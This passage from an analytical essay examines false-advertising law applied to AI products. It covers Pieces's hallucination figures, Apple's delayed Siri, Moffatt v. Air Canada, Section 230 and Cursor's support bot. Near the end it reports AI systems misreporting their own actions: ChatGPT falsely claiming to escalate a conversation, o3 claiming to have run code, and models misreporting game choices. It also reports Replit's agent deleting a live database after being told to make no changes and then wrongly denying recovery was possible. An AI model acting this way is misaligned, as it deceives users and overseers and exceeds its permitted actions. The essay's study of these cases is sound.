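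A hallucination rate also normally excludes omissions. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy contains no hallucination, but it may put the patient in more danger than a made-up detail would. Missing details were the main remaining concern in a hospital trial summarized in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). An advertisement could therefore state an accurate hallucination rate and still give a hospital the false net impression that dangerous mistakes of every kind were that rare.

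An error rate also depends on how the software is used. Pieces listed "human-in-the-loop supervision" among the methods behind its low rate. If people corrected some summaries before anyone counted the errors, the rate reflects their work as well as the software's. A hospital that used the summaries with less supervision could then expect more errors.

Workado's "98% accuracy" claim could have misled customers even if they had all used the detector on academic writing. The students' results imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.3 percent of human-written abstracts. Workado's advertisements specifically mentioned professors grading essays. If the detector did equally well on essays, and a university checked 1,000 of them, 50 written by ChatGPT, it would catch nearly all 50 but also flag about 31 of the 950 honest ones. Nearly four in ten of the accused students would be innocent, while someone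 who had read the advertised figure would probably expect about two in a hundred.

Requiring a company to define its metrics, as Texas did, would correct some of these impressions. A hospital that knows which errors count as "severe" can ask about the others. But a definition doesn't show that the company checked enough summaries to support the number.

### How many summaries Pieces would have had to check

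Suppose doctors had compared a random sample of Pieces's summaries with the full patient records and found no severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 100,000 with no severe errors would be weak support for "less than 1 in 100,000", because a product with a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, which just misses that standard, would produce such a sample about 37 percent of the time.

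Statisticians usually accept no more than a 5 percent chance of such a false pass, which is what 95 percent confidence means here. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a sample size of about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the doctors would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, and if they found two, about 630,000.

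Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had plenty to check, but checking them takes a long time. At five minutes each, 300,000 summaries would take one doctor 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. If the reviewers overlooked half of the severe errors, the required number of summaries would double.

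Counting the corrections that hospital staff make as they work would be much cheaper, and the 2023 press release quoted a hospital's chief medical officer praising how few edits clinicians had made. But few edits are only modest evidence of few errors, because a doctor who relies on a summary to avoid reading the whole record may not notice that it is wrong.

Published safety reviews are far too small to support a claim like Pieces's. In the trial that epocrates summarized, reviewers gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries and judged none likely to cause severe harm or death. By the rule of three, that result supports a rate below 3 percent, a limit 3,000 times the maximum rate Pieces advertised. The result is still encouraging, and a company could honestly report it as no severe cases in 100.

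The same arithmetic applies to an assistant's statements about its own actions. If the company behind the email assistant ran 1,000 test commands and found no false "Done, I've sent it", it could claim that fewer than 0.3 percent of confirmations are false. If the product confirms 10,000 emails a day, almost 30 of those confirmations could still be false. And if the assistant told a user that it was "99.99 percent reliable", a figure nobody at the company had chosen, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a false confirmation to support it.

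### When the test does not match the users

The rule of three works only if the sample resembles what users will give the product. In 2023 Pieces said its software would soon go live in children's hospitals. Suppose it had checked 300,000 summaries for adults and found no severe errors, and that children's summaries later made up 5 percent of its output. The test would provide no direct evidence about the children's summaries. If 1 in every 1,000 of those had a severe error, the overall rate would be at least 1 in 20,000, or five times the advertised maximum, even with no errors for adults.

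Adding children to the sample in proportion to their numbers would only partly solve this. A sample of 300,000 would then include 15,000 children's summaries. If the whole sample were clean, the company could truthfully advertise 1 in 100,000 overall, but a children's hospital would have evidence only for a rate below 1 in 5,000. To support the advertised rate for children alone, Pieces would need another 300,000 clean summaries, all for children.

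Workado's detector gives some idea of how large these shifts can be. Its error rate was 1.8 percent on research abstracts and at least 25.5 percent on non-academic text, about fourteen times as high. The share of AI-written text it missed rose from 0.3 percent to 46.8 percent. Hospital summaries are a different task, and nothing suggests that Pieces's software deteriorated this much between hospitals. But a fourteenfold increase would turn a rate of 1 in 100,000 into about 1 in 7,000, and a clean test in the original setting would not reveal it. Pieces also customized its output for each client, so even hospitals with similar patients may not have been using exactly the same product.

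A narrower claim would take much less work to support, as it would have for DoNotPay. If doctors checked 3,000 randomly chosen summaries of adult patients at one hospital and found no severe errors, Pieces could define "severe" and advertise a severe error rate below 1 in 1,000 for adult patients at that hospital. At five minutes a summary, the checking would take 250 hours.

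## Apple's Siri: features advertised before they existed

Unlike the disputes with Workado and Pieces, which were about how well existing software worked, the dispute over Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, was about features that customers could not yet use. Apple advertised new abilities for Siri while it was still developing them, sold tens of millions of phones, and then announced that the new Siri would be late. Buyers sued, disputing only marketing claims, and in May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing.

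### From demonstration to delay

At its June 2024 developers' conference, Apple presented Apple Intelligence, a set of more than 20 AI features for its devices. They included a more personal Siri that would use a user's information and what was on the screen, and carry out tasks across several apps.

Apple promoted the new Siri heavily when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey needs the name of a man she has met before, and Siri finds it by searching her email, calendar and messages, according to PhoneArena's *Certain iPhone owners are one step closer to receiving their share*. No iPhone on sale could do this. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was then a "barely working prototype".

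Apple released other Apple Intelligence features in stages from October 2024. On 7 March 2025 a spokesperson said that the Siri features would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple expected to release them in the coming year, according to an investor complaint from the law firm Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann (2025). Apple then withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months (The Washington Times, 2026). Peter Landsheft was the first buyer to sue, on 19 March. Apple had still not delivered the new Siri when the settlement became public in May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

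### "Available Now" and the footnotes

The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, reviewed Apple's claims as part of its routine monitoring. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) summarizes the result. Apple's web page said "Available Now" at the top, above descriptions of features such as Genmoji, which makes custom emoji, and Siri's integration with ChatGPT. Footnotes and small print qualified the claim.

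This is a simple application of net impression. Shoppers tend to read a heading as applying to everything beneath it. The Division found that this one reasonably conveyed that all the listed features were available when the phones went on sale, but Apple released them in updates between October 2024 and March 2025. The Division found the footnotes neither conspicuous enough nor close enough to the claims they qualified. As in *Cyberspace.com*, the small print did not correct the main message. Apple could have avoided the problem by printing an expected date beside each feature.

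By the time the Division announced its decision in April 2025, Apple had released the features covered by the decision. The Division still found that the claims lacked support when Apple first made them, because someone buying in September had to decide based on the page as it read then. Apple disagreed with these findings but agreed to follow the recommendations, and it removed "Available Now" from the banner, as 9to5Mac's *Apple told to remove ‘Available now’ from Apple Intelligence page* reported.

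The new Siri features appeared under the same heading, but the Division did not rule on them. Apple had told the Division during the inquiry that the features would be late. It had also changed its promotional material and permanently dropped a video called "More Personal Siri". The plaintiffs' lawyers later told the court the Division had found that "available now" conveyed that the updated Siri was available at launch. That is a natural inference from the page's layout, but the Division's published summary does not go that far.

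A decision by the Division can also hurt a company in court. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs quoted the Division's findings in their amended complaint as evidence that the advertising was deceptive and material.

### Promises about future features

"Available now" is false if the feature isn't there. "Coming next spring" is harder to judge, because an honest forecast can turn out wrong.

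The FTC dealt with both kinds of claim in an earlier case against Apple. In the 1990s, Apple told buyers of certain Performa computers that they could upgrade to its newer PowerPC technology. The FTC alleged that Apple had falsely claimed both that the upgrade was available at the time of purchase and that it would be available within a reasonable time afterwards. Buyers had to wait more than a year, and the upgrade then cost almost as much as a new PowerPC computer. Apple agreed in a settlement to offer the upgrade at less than half its original price and to refund $776 to people who had already bought it (The Roanoke Times, 1997). The FTC treated the promise as deceptive even though Apple eventually delivered the upgrade.

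Under the substantiation rule, a company should have good grounds for a release date when it forecasts one. If the email company advertised that its assistant "will send your messages by spring", the FTC could ask for the engineering schedule and the results from any working prototype. The company would have a reasonable defence if it had good evidence and then hit an unforeseeable problem, but not if it had based the date only on hope and a marketing deadline, even if the feature arrived on time.

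For Siri, much would therefore depend on what Apple's engineers knew in June and September 2024. According to 9to5Mac, Apple argued in the separate investor suit that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the two features would take longer than expected. That argument is a good defense against a charge of fraud but a weaker one under section 5, which does not require intent.

The Ramsey commercial is also harder to defend than the June presentation. The June audience was watching a preview of software that nobody could yet buy. The commercial showed a person using the feature successfully, and Apple ran it while selling the phone. Many viewers would reasonably have concluded that a new iPhone could already do the same.

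### The plaintiffs' case and Apple's reply

Clarkson Law Firm's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes how the court combined Landsheft's suit with seven similar ones as *Landsheft v. Apple*. The combined complaint of July 2025 named 69 plaintiffs and made 54 claims, mostly under state consumer protection laws. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had saturated the market with advertisements for Siri features that did not exist. Each said they would not have bought the phone, or would have paid significantly less, if they had known the truth, so their alleged injury was overpaying for a phone that otherwise worked.

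Apple asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025. Its lawyers argued that the delay of just two features, Siri's awareness of personal context and its ability to control apps, "cannot support" the plaintiffs' "sweeping claims", as MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025) reported. Apple said it had delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features and had made clear from the start that the features would arrive over time. It added that the plaintiffs were still using their phones, had alleged no defect in them, and would get the missing features free in a later update, according to the passage quoted in iDrop News' *Apple Pushes Back Against ‘Baseless’ Siri Lawsuit*.

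This argument does little to show that the Siri advertising was accurate, because delivering 20 features does not make a claim about another one true. It is more relevant to whether the missing features mattered to buyers and how much money those buyers lost. Apple's statement that features would arrive "over time" is a better defence of the advertising's accuracy, but only if it reached the people who saw the commercial. Even then, a buyer could have taken it to mean weeks rather than years.

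Apple also argued that the plaintiffs had not properly alleged reliance, that is, that they had seen particular Siri claims and acted on them. The FTC does not have to prove reliance in a section 5 case, but private plaintiffs often do, and it is hard to prove for millions of people who saw different advertisements or none. The two sides reached a settlement in principle in December 2025, before the judge ruled on any of these arguments.

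### Whether one feature among many is material

A claim can be material without being the main reason for a purchase. But materiality is difficult to judge for a phone, because people replace phones for many reasons, such as a cracked screen, a weak battery or a better camera. Apple pointed out that many of these reasons have nothing to do with Siri.

The plaintiffs cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in the upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. This is useful but limited evidence, because a feature can rank first among AI features and still matter much less to buyers than the camera. After the delay, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that Apple would have fewer features to speed up iPhone upgrades, which suggests that they expected Siri to affect sales.

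Apple's choice of advertising is probably better evidence. Apple had more than 20 AI features to promote, and it gave the new Siri its own commercial with a well-known actor. A court could infer, much as in *Kraft*, that Apple would not have spent so much advertising Siri unless it expected Siri to sell phones.

The plaintiffs also tried to measure the effect on price. Their survey expert, Steven Gaskin, used choice-based conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical products that differ in features and price. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature adds to what they will pay. If people were equally likely to choose a phone with "AI Enhanced Siri" at $1,110 and an otherwise identical phone with "Basic Siri" at $1,049, the enhanced version would be worth about $61 to them.

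Gaskin put the premium at 5.5 percent of the phone's price. A second expert, Colin Weir, applied this to an average price of about $1,110 to get $61.06 per phone. He then multiplied that amount by 37,078,131 phones to get a maximum loss of about $2.26 billion.

A price-premium survey suits a product with many features better than asking buyers whether they would have refused to buy it. Most iPhone owners might have bought the phone anyway, like the shoppers in Kraft's survey, but a price-premium survey also counts people who would have bought it only at a lower price. If the 5.5 percent premium is even roughly right, it supports materiality, because a feature worth $61 to the average buyer would probably change some decisions. Even a much smaller premium could establish materiality, though it would reduce the damages.

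There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of $61. A survey that names Siri as one of a few differences between phones draws more attention to it than a shop does. The price of a phone also depends on what Apple would have charged without the feature, not only on what buyers would pay for it. The survey also compared having the enhanced Siri with not having it, whereas Apple said the features were only late. If a buyer kept a phone for four years, the new Siri arrived after two, and its value were spread evenly over the four years, the loss would be about $30.

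### Why $7 per phone can become $61

The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale. The lawyers counted about 36 million buyers and 37 million phones. The $250 million, divided equally, comes to $6.94 per buyer or $6.74 per phone.

The plaintiffs' lawyers planned to ask for up to $70 million in fees and $600,000 in expenses from the settlement. Running the settlement would cost about $5.4 million, and the named plaintiffs would share $130,000. If the court approves all these deductions, about $174 million would remain, or $4.69 per phone.

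But only people who file a valid claim are paid. Claimants must state that they expected to receive one of the new Siri features when they bought the phone and did not receive it. The standard payment is $25 per phone, which can fall if many people claim or rise to $95 if few do. With $174 million to share, the payments would be roughly as follows:

| Phones claimed for | Share of eligible phones | Payment per phone |
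|---|---|---|
| 1.83 million | 5% | $95 |
| 2.85 million | 8% | $61 |
| 6.95 million | 19% | $25 |
| 37.08 million | 100% | $4.69 |

In three earlier Apple settlements that the lawyers listed for comparison, 2.6 to 3.6 percent of the class filed claims. At 3.6 percent, the money would come to about $130 per phone, so payments would be capped at $95. Any money that the parties could not practically distribute to buyers would go to another recipient approved by the court, and none would return to Apple.

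In November 2026 the lawyers estimated from early claims that each claimant would probably receive at least $61.06 per phone (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). Claimants could therefore recover the entire alleged overpayment on their phones, even though the fund equals only 11 percent of the alleged total, because more than nine in ten eligible phones would go unclaimed.

Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. The deadline for claims is 21 December 2026. PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reported that the court moved the final hearing from September 2027 to 24 February 2027. Nobody will receive a payment unless Wise gives final approval.

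### What the settlement decides

The settlement does not establish that Apple's advertising was deceptive. Judge Wise did not rule on the merits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She certified the buyers as a class only for the settlement, so she did not decide whether their claims could be tried together.

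Five of the named plaintiffs objected that the settlement treated claims of very different value alike. Wise disagreed, writing that the underlying value of the Siri features was the same across all eligible phones. Wise gave this as a reason for paying every claimant at the same rate, without finding that the features were worth $61 or that Apple had misled anyone about them.

If Wise gives final approval, buyers who have not opted out by 21 December will lose the right to sue Apple over the same facts, even if they never file a claim. The investors' suits will continue, because the settlement does not cover them.

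One reason the plaintiffs' lawyers gave for settling was that there were few trial court opinions on AI products and virtually no appellate ones. Because *Landsheft* ended early, it did not resolve whether buyers lose anything once a late feature arrives. Other companies are likely to argue that they don't, as Apple did, relying on *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard Co.* (2013). In that case, a court refused to certify a class after a software update because the plaintiffs "now have just what they paid for".

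This argument is more about buyers' losses than about deception. A free update in 2026 might reduce or eliminate what Apple owed a person who bought a phone in September 2024, but it would not change what the commercial led that person to believe. Even if a court accepted the argument in a private suit, the FTC could still seek an order against the advertising, because it can establish deception under section 5 without proving that buyers lost money.

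## Moffatt v. Air Canada: whether a company answers for what its chatbot says

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the disputed words came from a chatbot, whereas people at the company chose them in the disputes over DoNotPay, Workado, Pieces and Siri. The case is a useful starting point for deciding whether a chatbot's statements count as the company's, because Air Canada directly denied responsibility for what its chatbot said. However, the case is Canadian and concerned a refund rule rather than the abilities of an AI product.

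### What the chatbot told the traveller

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept claims after travel.

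Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price for C$1,640.36 in total, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The wording is his paraphrase, although a BBC report quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) presents it as the airline's own statement. Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and reasoned that the company was responsible for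 everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading representation, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was available through the link. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another, which resembles the Ninth Circuit's treatment of the small print in *Cyberspace.com*. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two small addition errors in the decision appear to have left Moffatt C$20 short.)

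The decision has very little force as precedent and does not bind Canadian courts, let alone American ones. It came from a small claims tribunal that considered the case on paper, with no lawyer for Moffatt and an employee representing the airline. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

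The finding of carelessness has especially weak support. Rivers relied on Air Canada's failure to explain why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. He had no evidence about how the airline tested its chatbot, and a company with good test records might accept that the chatbot's statements were the company's own and still defeat a negligence claim. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so the false answer may have been scripted rather than hallucinated. On his blog, Barry Sookman (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

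### Why the words usually count as the company's

A company can communicate only through people or things, such as sales staff, printed labels and recorded messages. American law generally holds it responsible for what an employee tells customers if talking to customers is part of the job, even if the employee gets the facts wrong or ignores instructions. This is because the company chose who would deal with the public, and customers usually can't see what instructions it gave. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot be an employee or an agent in the strict sense. This tends to strengthen the case for holding the company responsible, because the chatbot itself cannot be. The law treats a chatbot more like a recorded message, as a tool of the company that uses it.

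In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of an AI assistant in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, but its ruling helped the AI company. Perplexity's assistant could shop on Amazon at a user's request. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that under the federal anti-hacking statute the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

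An assistant's false claims about itself are hard to blame on the user, though an AI company might argue by analogy that users are responsible for whatever an assistant generates at their request. An assistant shopping on Amazon acts for its user in dealings with someone else. When an email assistant falsely replies "Done, I've sent it", it misleads the user, and it would be odd to hold her responsible for that. The judges in the Perplexity case also expressly left open whether the company could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

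Section 5 bans deceptive "acts or practices", and offering customers an assistant is an act of the company. None of the three elements of deception depends on who or what wrote the words, and the FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive.

*Does Your AI Chatbot 'Hallucinate'?*, by the law firm Fenwick & West, notes that the FTC believes its authority covers what chatbots tell consumers. That position seems right, but the cases against DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI did not test it, because they concerned marketing claims.

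### Laws against blaming the AI

Utah and California have passed laws that stop defendants from using an AI system's role as a defence. Utah's came first, in its AI Policy Act of 2024. Under the current version, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defendants cannot defend themselves by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement", committed the unlawful act or helped bring about the violation.

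This provision applies only to statutes that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. Those include the state's main law on deceptive sales practices, so the company behind the email assistant could not defend against a charge under that law by saying that the model wrote "Done, I've sent it". But a claim like Moffatt's would fall outside the provision, because negligent misrepresentation is judge-made law. The definition of generative AI also covers only systems with "non-scripted outputs", which excludes a chatbot that gives prepared answers. The Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026) extended the same principle to libel and slander.

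California's law, AB 316, is broader. It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code and, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, took effect on 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused them harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and the legislature amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained.

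The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, and cited *Moffatt* as a case in which one had tried. AB 316 may therefore change few results. Under the bill, the email company could not argue that its assistant acted on its own, but in a negligence case it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the false confirmation. That argument would help it much less against a deception claim that does not require fault.

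Neither law makes a false statement unlawful by itself, so a plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim. It is unclear whether AB 316 helps the state's attorney general, who sues on behalf of the public, because its text refers to harm "to the plaintiff".

### Suppliers, user-written characters and leading questions

Many companies build assistants on models licensed from another developer. If the email company did this, its subscribers would know only the brand on the product, and a court would probably attribute the assistant's words to that company. The company could then try to recover its losses from the developer under their contract. In California, neither company could blame the AI, but each could offer evidence that the other was at fault. The FTC would find it harder to hold a developer liable if it supplied only the model, because the agency's order in the Rytr case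 limits when a supplier is liable for its customers' deception.

It is also harder to attribute a false claim to the company if a user wrote part of it, as may happen with Character.AI's user-made characters. Suppose one user creates a character called "Dr Lee, licensed psychiatrist", and the company's model later gives another user an invented licence number.

A user may also coax a false statement out of an assistant. If the subscriber types "Say that you've sent it" and the assistant complies, the statement doesn't mislead her, because she dictated it. A deception claim would fail for that reason, even if a court attributed the statement to the company.

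Companies may try to take this argument further. xAI has sued a user whom it accuses of engineering prompts to defeat the safeguards on its Grok model and generate child sexual abuse material, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. But defeating safeguards is very different from asking a leading question. "You can send emails, can't you?" is a normal question from a customer, and a company should expect it. If the assistant wrongly agrees, the customer has done nothing to forfeit her claim.

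### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the main reason Facebook is generally not liable for libels that its users post. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". This federal law overrides conflicting state laws, so if it covered generated text, it could defeat many state claims over what an AI assistant says about itself. But a company loses the protection for any information that it is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing.

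Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, set out the case for immunity. A generative tool's output depends on what the user types, and the tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Courts have protected other tools that were neutral in this sense, such as one that suggested advertising keywords and let the advertiser choose. AI companies may also argue that a model only remixes other people's writing from its training data.

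The Daily Journal replies that the remix argument should fail if the false statement did not exist anywhere until the chatbot generated it. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that human speech also rearranges words the speaker has encountered. Reason reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks the law doesn't protect companies from liability for what their chatbots generate.

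In March 2026, a federal trial court in California considered AI-written advertisements in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors in a nearly worthless Chinese stock alleged that scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to improve fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) recounts that when a Reuters journalist tested the tool by requesting an advertisement about 10 percent weekly returns, the tool added a promise of its own, "steady weekly income with our proven system". Chief Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' prompting, but wrote that it was "still the creation of Meta", and he refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. On the same day, he applied Section 230 in *Suddeth v. Meta* because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's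 algorithms had spread advertisements created by scammers.

*Bouck* is weak authority because Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true, and his ruling does not bind other courts. He dismissed the case in June on a different ground, as *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains on Eric Goldman's blog. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped create the false statements. But that argument meant they were suing over false statements that induced people to buy shares, and a federal securities statute bars state-law suits of that kind.

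A subscriber suing over the unsent email would not have this problem, because she could argue that the company created "Done, I've sent it" both to avoid Section 230 and to attribute the statement to the company. Her case against immunity would also be stronger than the one in *Bouck*, where scammers supplied the fraudulent idea. Nobody outside the company told the assistant that the email had been sent, and the model's training data could not have contained a report on an email that did not yet exist. Section 230 would be a more plausible defence if the assistant had quoted a review in which a customer wrongly said the product could send email.

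In his March ruling, Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it had been unaware the advertisements were fraudulent because its review process was largely automated. He said Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance on that basis. Eric Goldman's blog criticizes him for giving little thought to when a machine can "know" something. That question could matter if the FTC sought money under section 19, which has a stricter requirement of dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

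### Cursor's invented device limit

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them emailed customer support and received a reply from "Sam", an AI support bot. According to eWeek, the reply described "one device per subscription" as "a core security feature", but Cursor had no such limit.

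Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that users cancelled subscriptions as the news spread. Co-founder Michael Truell apologized on Reddit and said customers could use several machines. The company had changed its login security and was investigating whether that had caused the problem. It refunded the user who raised the issue and began labelling AI-written support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

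The dispute seems never to have reached a court, but it is closer to a capability misstatement than *Moffatt* is, because the bot was wrong about a feature of the product. The statement was express and false, and customers had good reason to believe it because it explained the logouts they were seeing. The cancellations are strong evidence that the statement was material. The bot's human name may have made it more convincing. Utah's disclosure rule might not have helped, because in an ordinary consumer transaction a company has to reveal that it is using AI only if the customer clearly asks.

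The bot made Cursor seem worse than it was, so Anysphere had no commercial reason to want the claim made, but that would be no defence under section 5. Financial loss would be harder to show, because a customer who cancelled also stopped paying. However, a customer who bought a second subscription for her laptop would have a clear claim for its price.

A support bot can also invent product features. The software company Panic says it asked WordPress how to customize the look of its email newsletters, which WordPress advertised as possible. The AI support bot described two settings, but support later confirmed that no such settings existed. If that account is right, a regulator could rely on the advertisement and would not need to attribute the bot's words to WordPress.

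## ChatGPT's false promise to report a conversation: an assistant misdescribes itself

In May 2025 ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, that it was passing their conversation to OpenAI's staff for review. It had no way to do this. Nobody at OpenAI had written the promise, so a deception case over it would have to hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT said about itself, as Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's words in *Moffatt*.

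### What ChatGPT told Brooks

Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for emails and recipes. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his suit against OpenAI, he asked it to explain pi, and over the next three weeks the conversation grew into a new theory of numbers. ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments, so he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. He asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He stopped after Google's Gemini told him the chance of his discoveries being true was "approaching 0%".

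Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, it said that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that OpenAI's safety staff would review the session by hand.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole exchange of more than a million words. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, that he knew as he read that ChatGPT lacked this ability, but its replies were so insistent that he began to doubt himself. He asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature since he left, and the company confirmed that it had not. According to Futurism, one of Adler's main recommendations was that AI companies stop misleading users about what their products can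 do.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The spokesperson said the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks, but did not mention the false promise.

Brooks had also emailed OpenAI's support address. He had to send several messages to reach a person, and Adler found most of the replies generic, such as advice on personalization settings. According to the Tech Justice Law Project complaint, an agent eventually conceded "a critical failure in the safeguards". A user who believed ChatGPT and sent no email would have made no report.

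The complaint's claims are allegations, and its lawyers seem to have adapted parts of it from another plaintiff's complaint, since it sometimes calls Brooks "her" and refers to the loss of an apartment. But its quotations of the promise match those in Adler's analysis, and OpenAI told Adler that ChatGPT had no power to make such a report. There is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT made a promise it could not keep.

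### Why assistants misdescribe themselves

A language model generates text that fits its training and the conversation so far. It can look up its own features only if engineers give it a way to do so. Most of its training text was written before the product was finished, so that text cannot describe the product accurately. The training text also includes many messages from human support staff, who routinely write "I've escalated this to our team" and are usually telling the truth. When an upset customer asks the model to report a conversation, it is likely to generate the same sentence, whether or not the software can send a report.

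The same model also runs in different products with different tools. The model behind the email assistant might be able to send messages in one company's product but only draft them in another's. Companies usually list the available tools in instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. But the list may not mention what is missing, and no company can anticipate every feature a user might ask about.

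Replit's AI coding agent made the opposite error in July 2025, when it falsely denied a feature. The agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to make no further changes, and then told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the agent had not had access to the right internal documents. The company could fix this problem fairly easily by making the agent search the product's documentation before answering.

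Training can also favour the false answer. Developers adjust models using ratings of their replies, and a rater who cannot check whether a report was sent will probably prefer "I've reported this" to "I can't do that". *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this process rewards the appearance of knowledge. In its example, a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo, and the model replied 3:47 PM, then later apologized for the confusion. OpenAI described a related problem in a passage quoted in the Tech Justice Law Project complaint, saying that in one update, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the update before Brooks's conversation began, so the update may not explain what happened to him.

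In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studied false claims that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model made about its own actions. The model had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run it, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a tester pointed out that a number it had supposedly checked was not prime, it said it had made a copying mistake. Transluce suggested that this happened partly because o3's private reasoning was removed between replies, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model no longer had those steps in its input and made up an account of them.

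Supplying the missing information may not always prevent false claims. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) reports on 18 models that played simple two-player games. In the basic version, the model chose option A or B and then wrote a message to its opponent, with its choice still in its input. Nobody told the models to deceive, but every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when a false message could win points. The game gave them a reason to mislead that Brooks's request did not, so this is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT. Still, it shows that a model can misreport an action it has just taken, even when its input correctly records that action.

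### How well models predict their own performance

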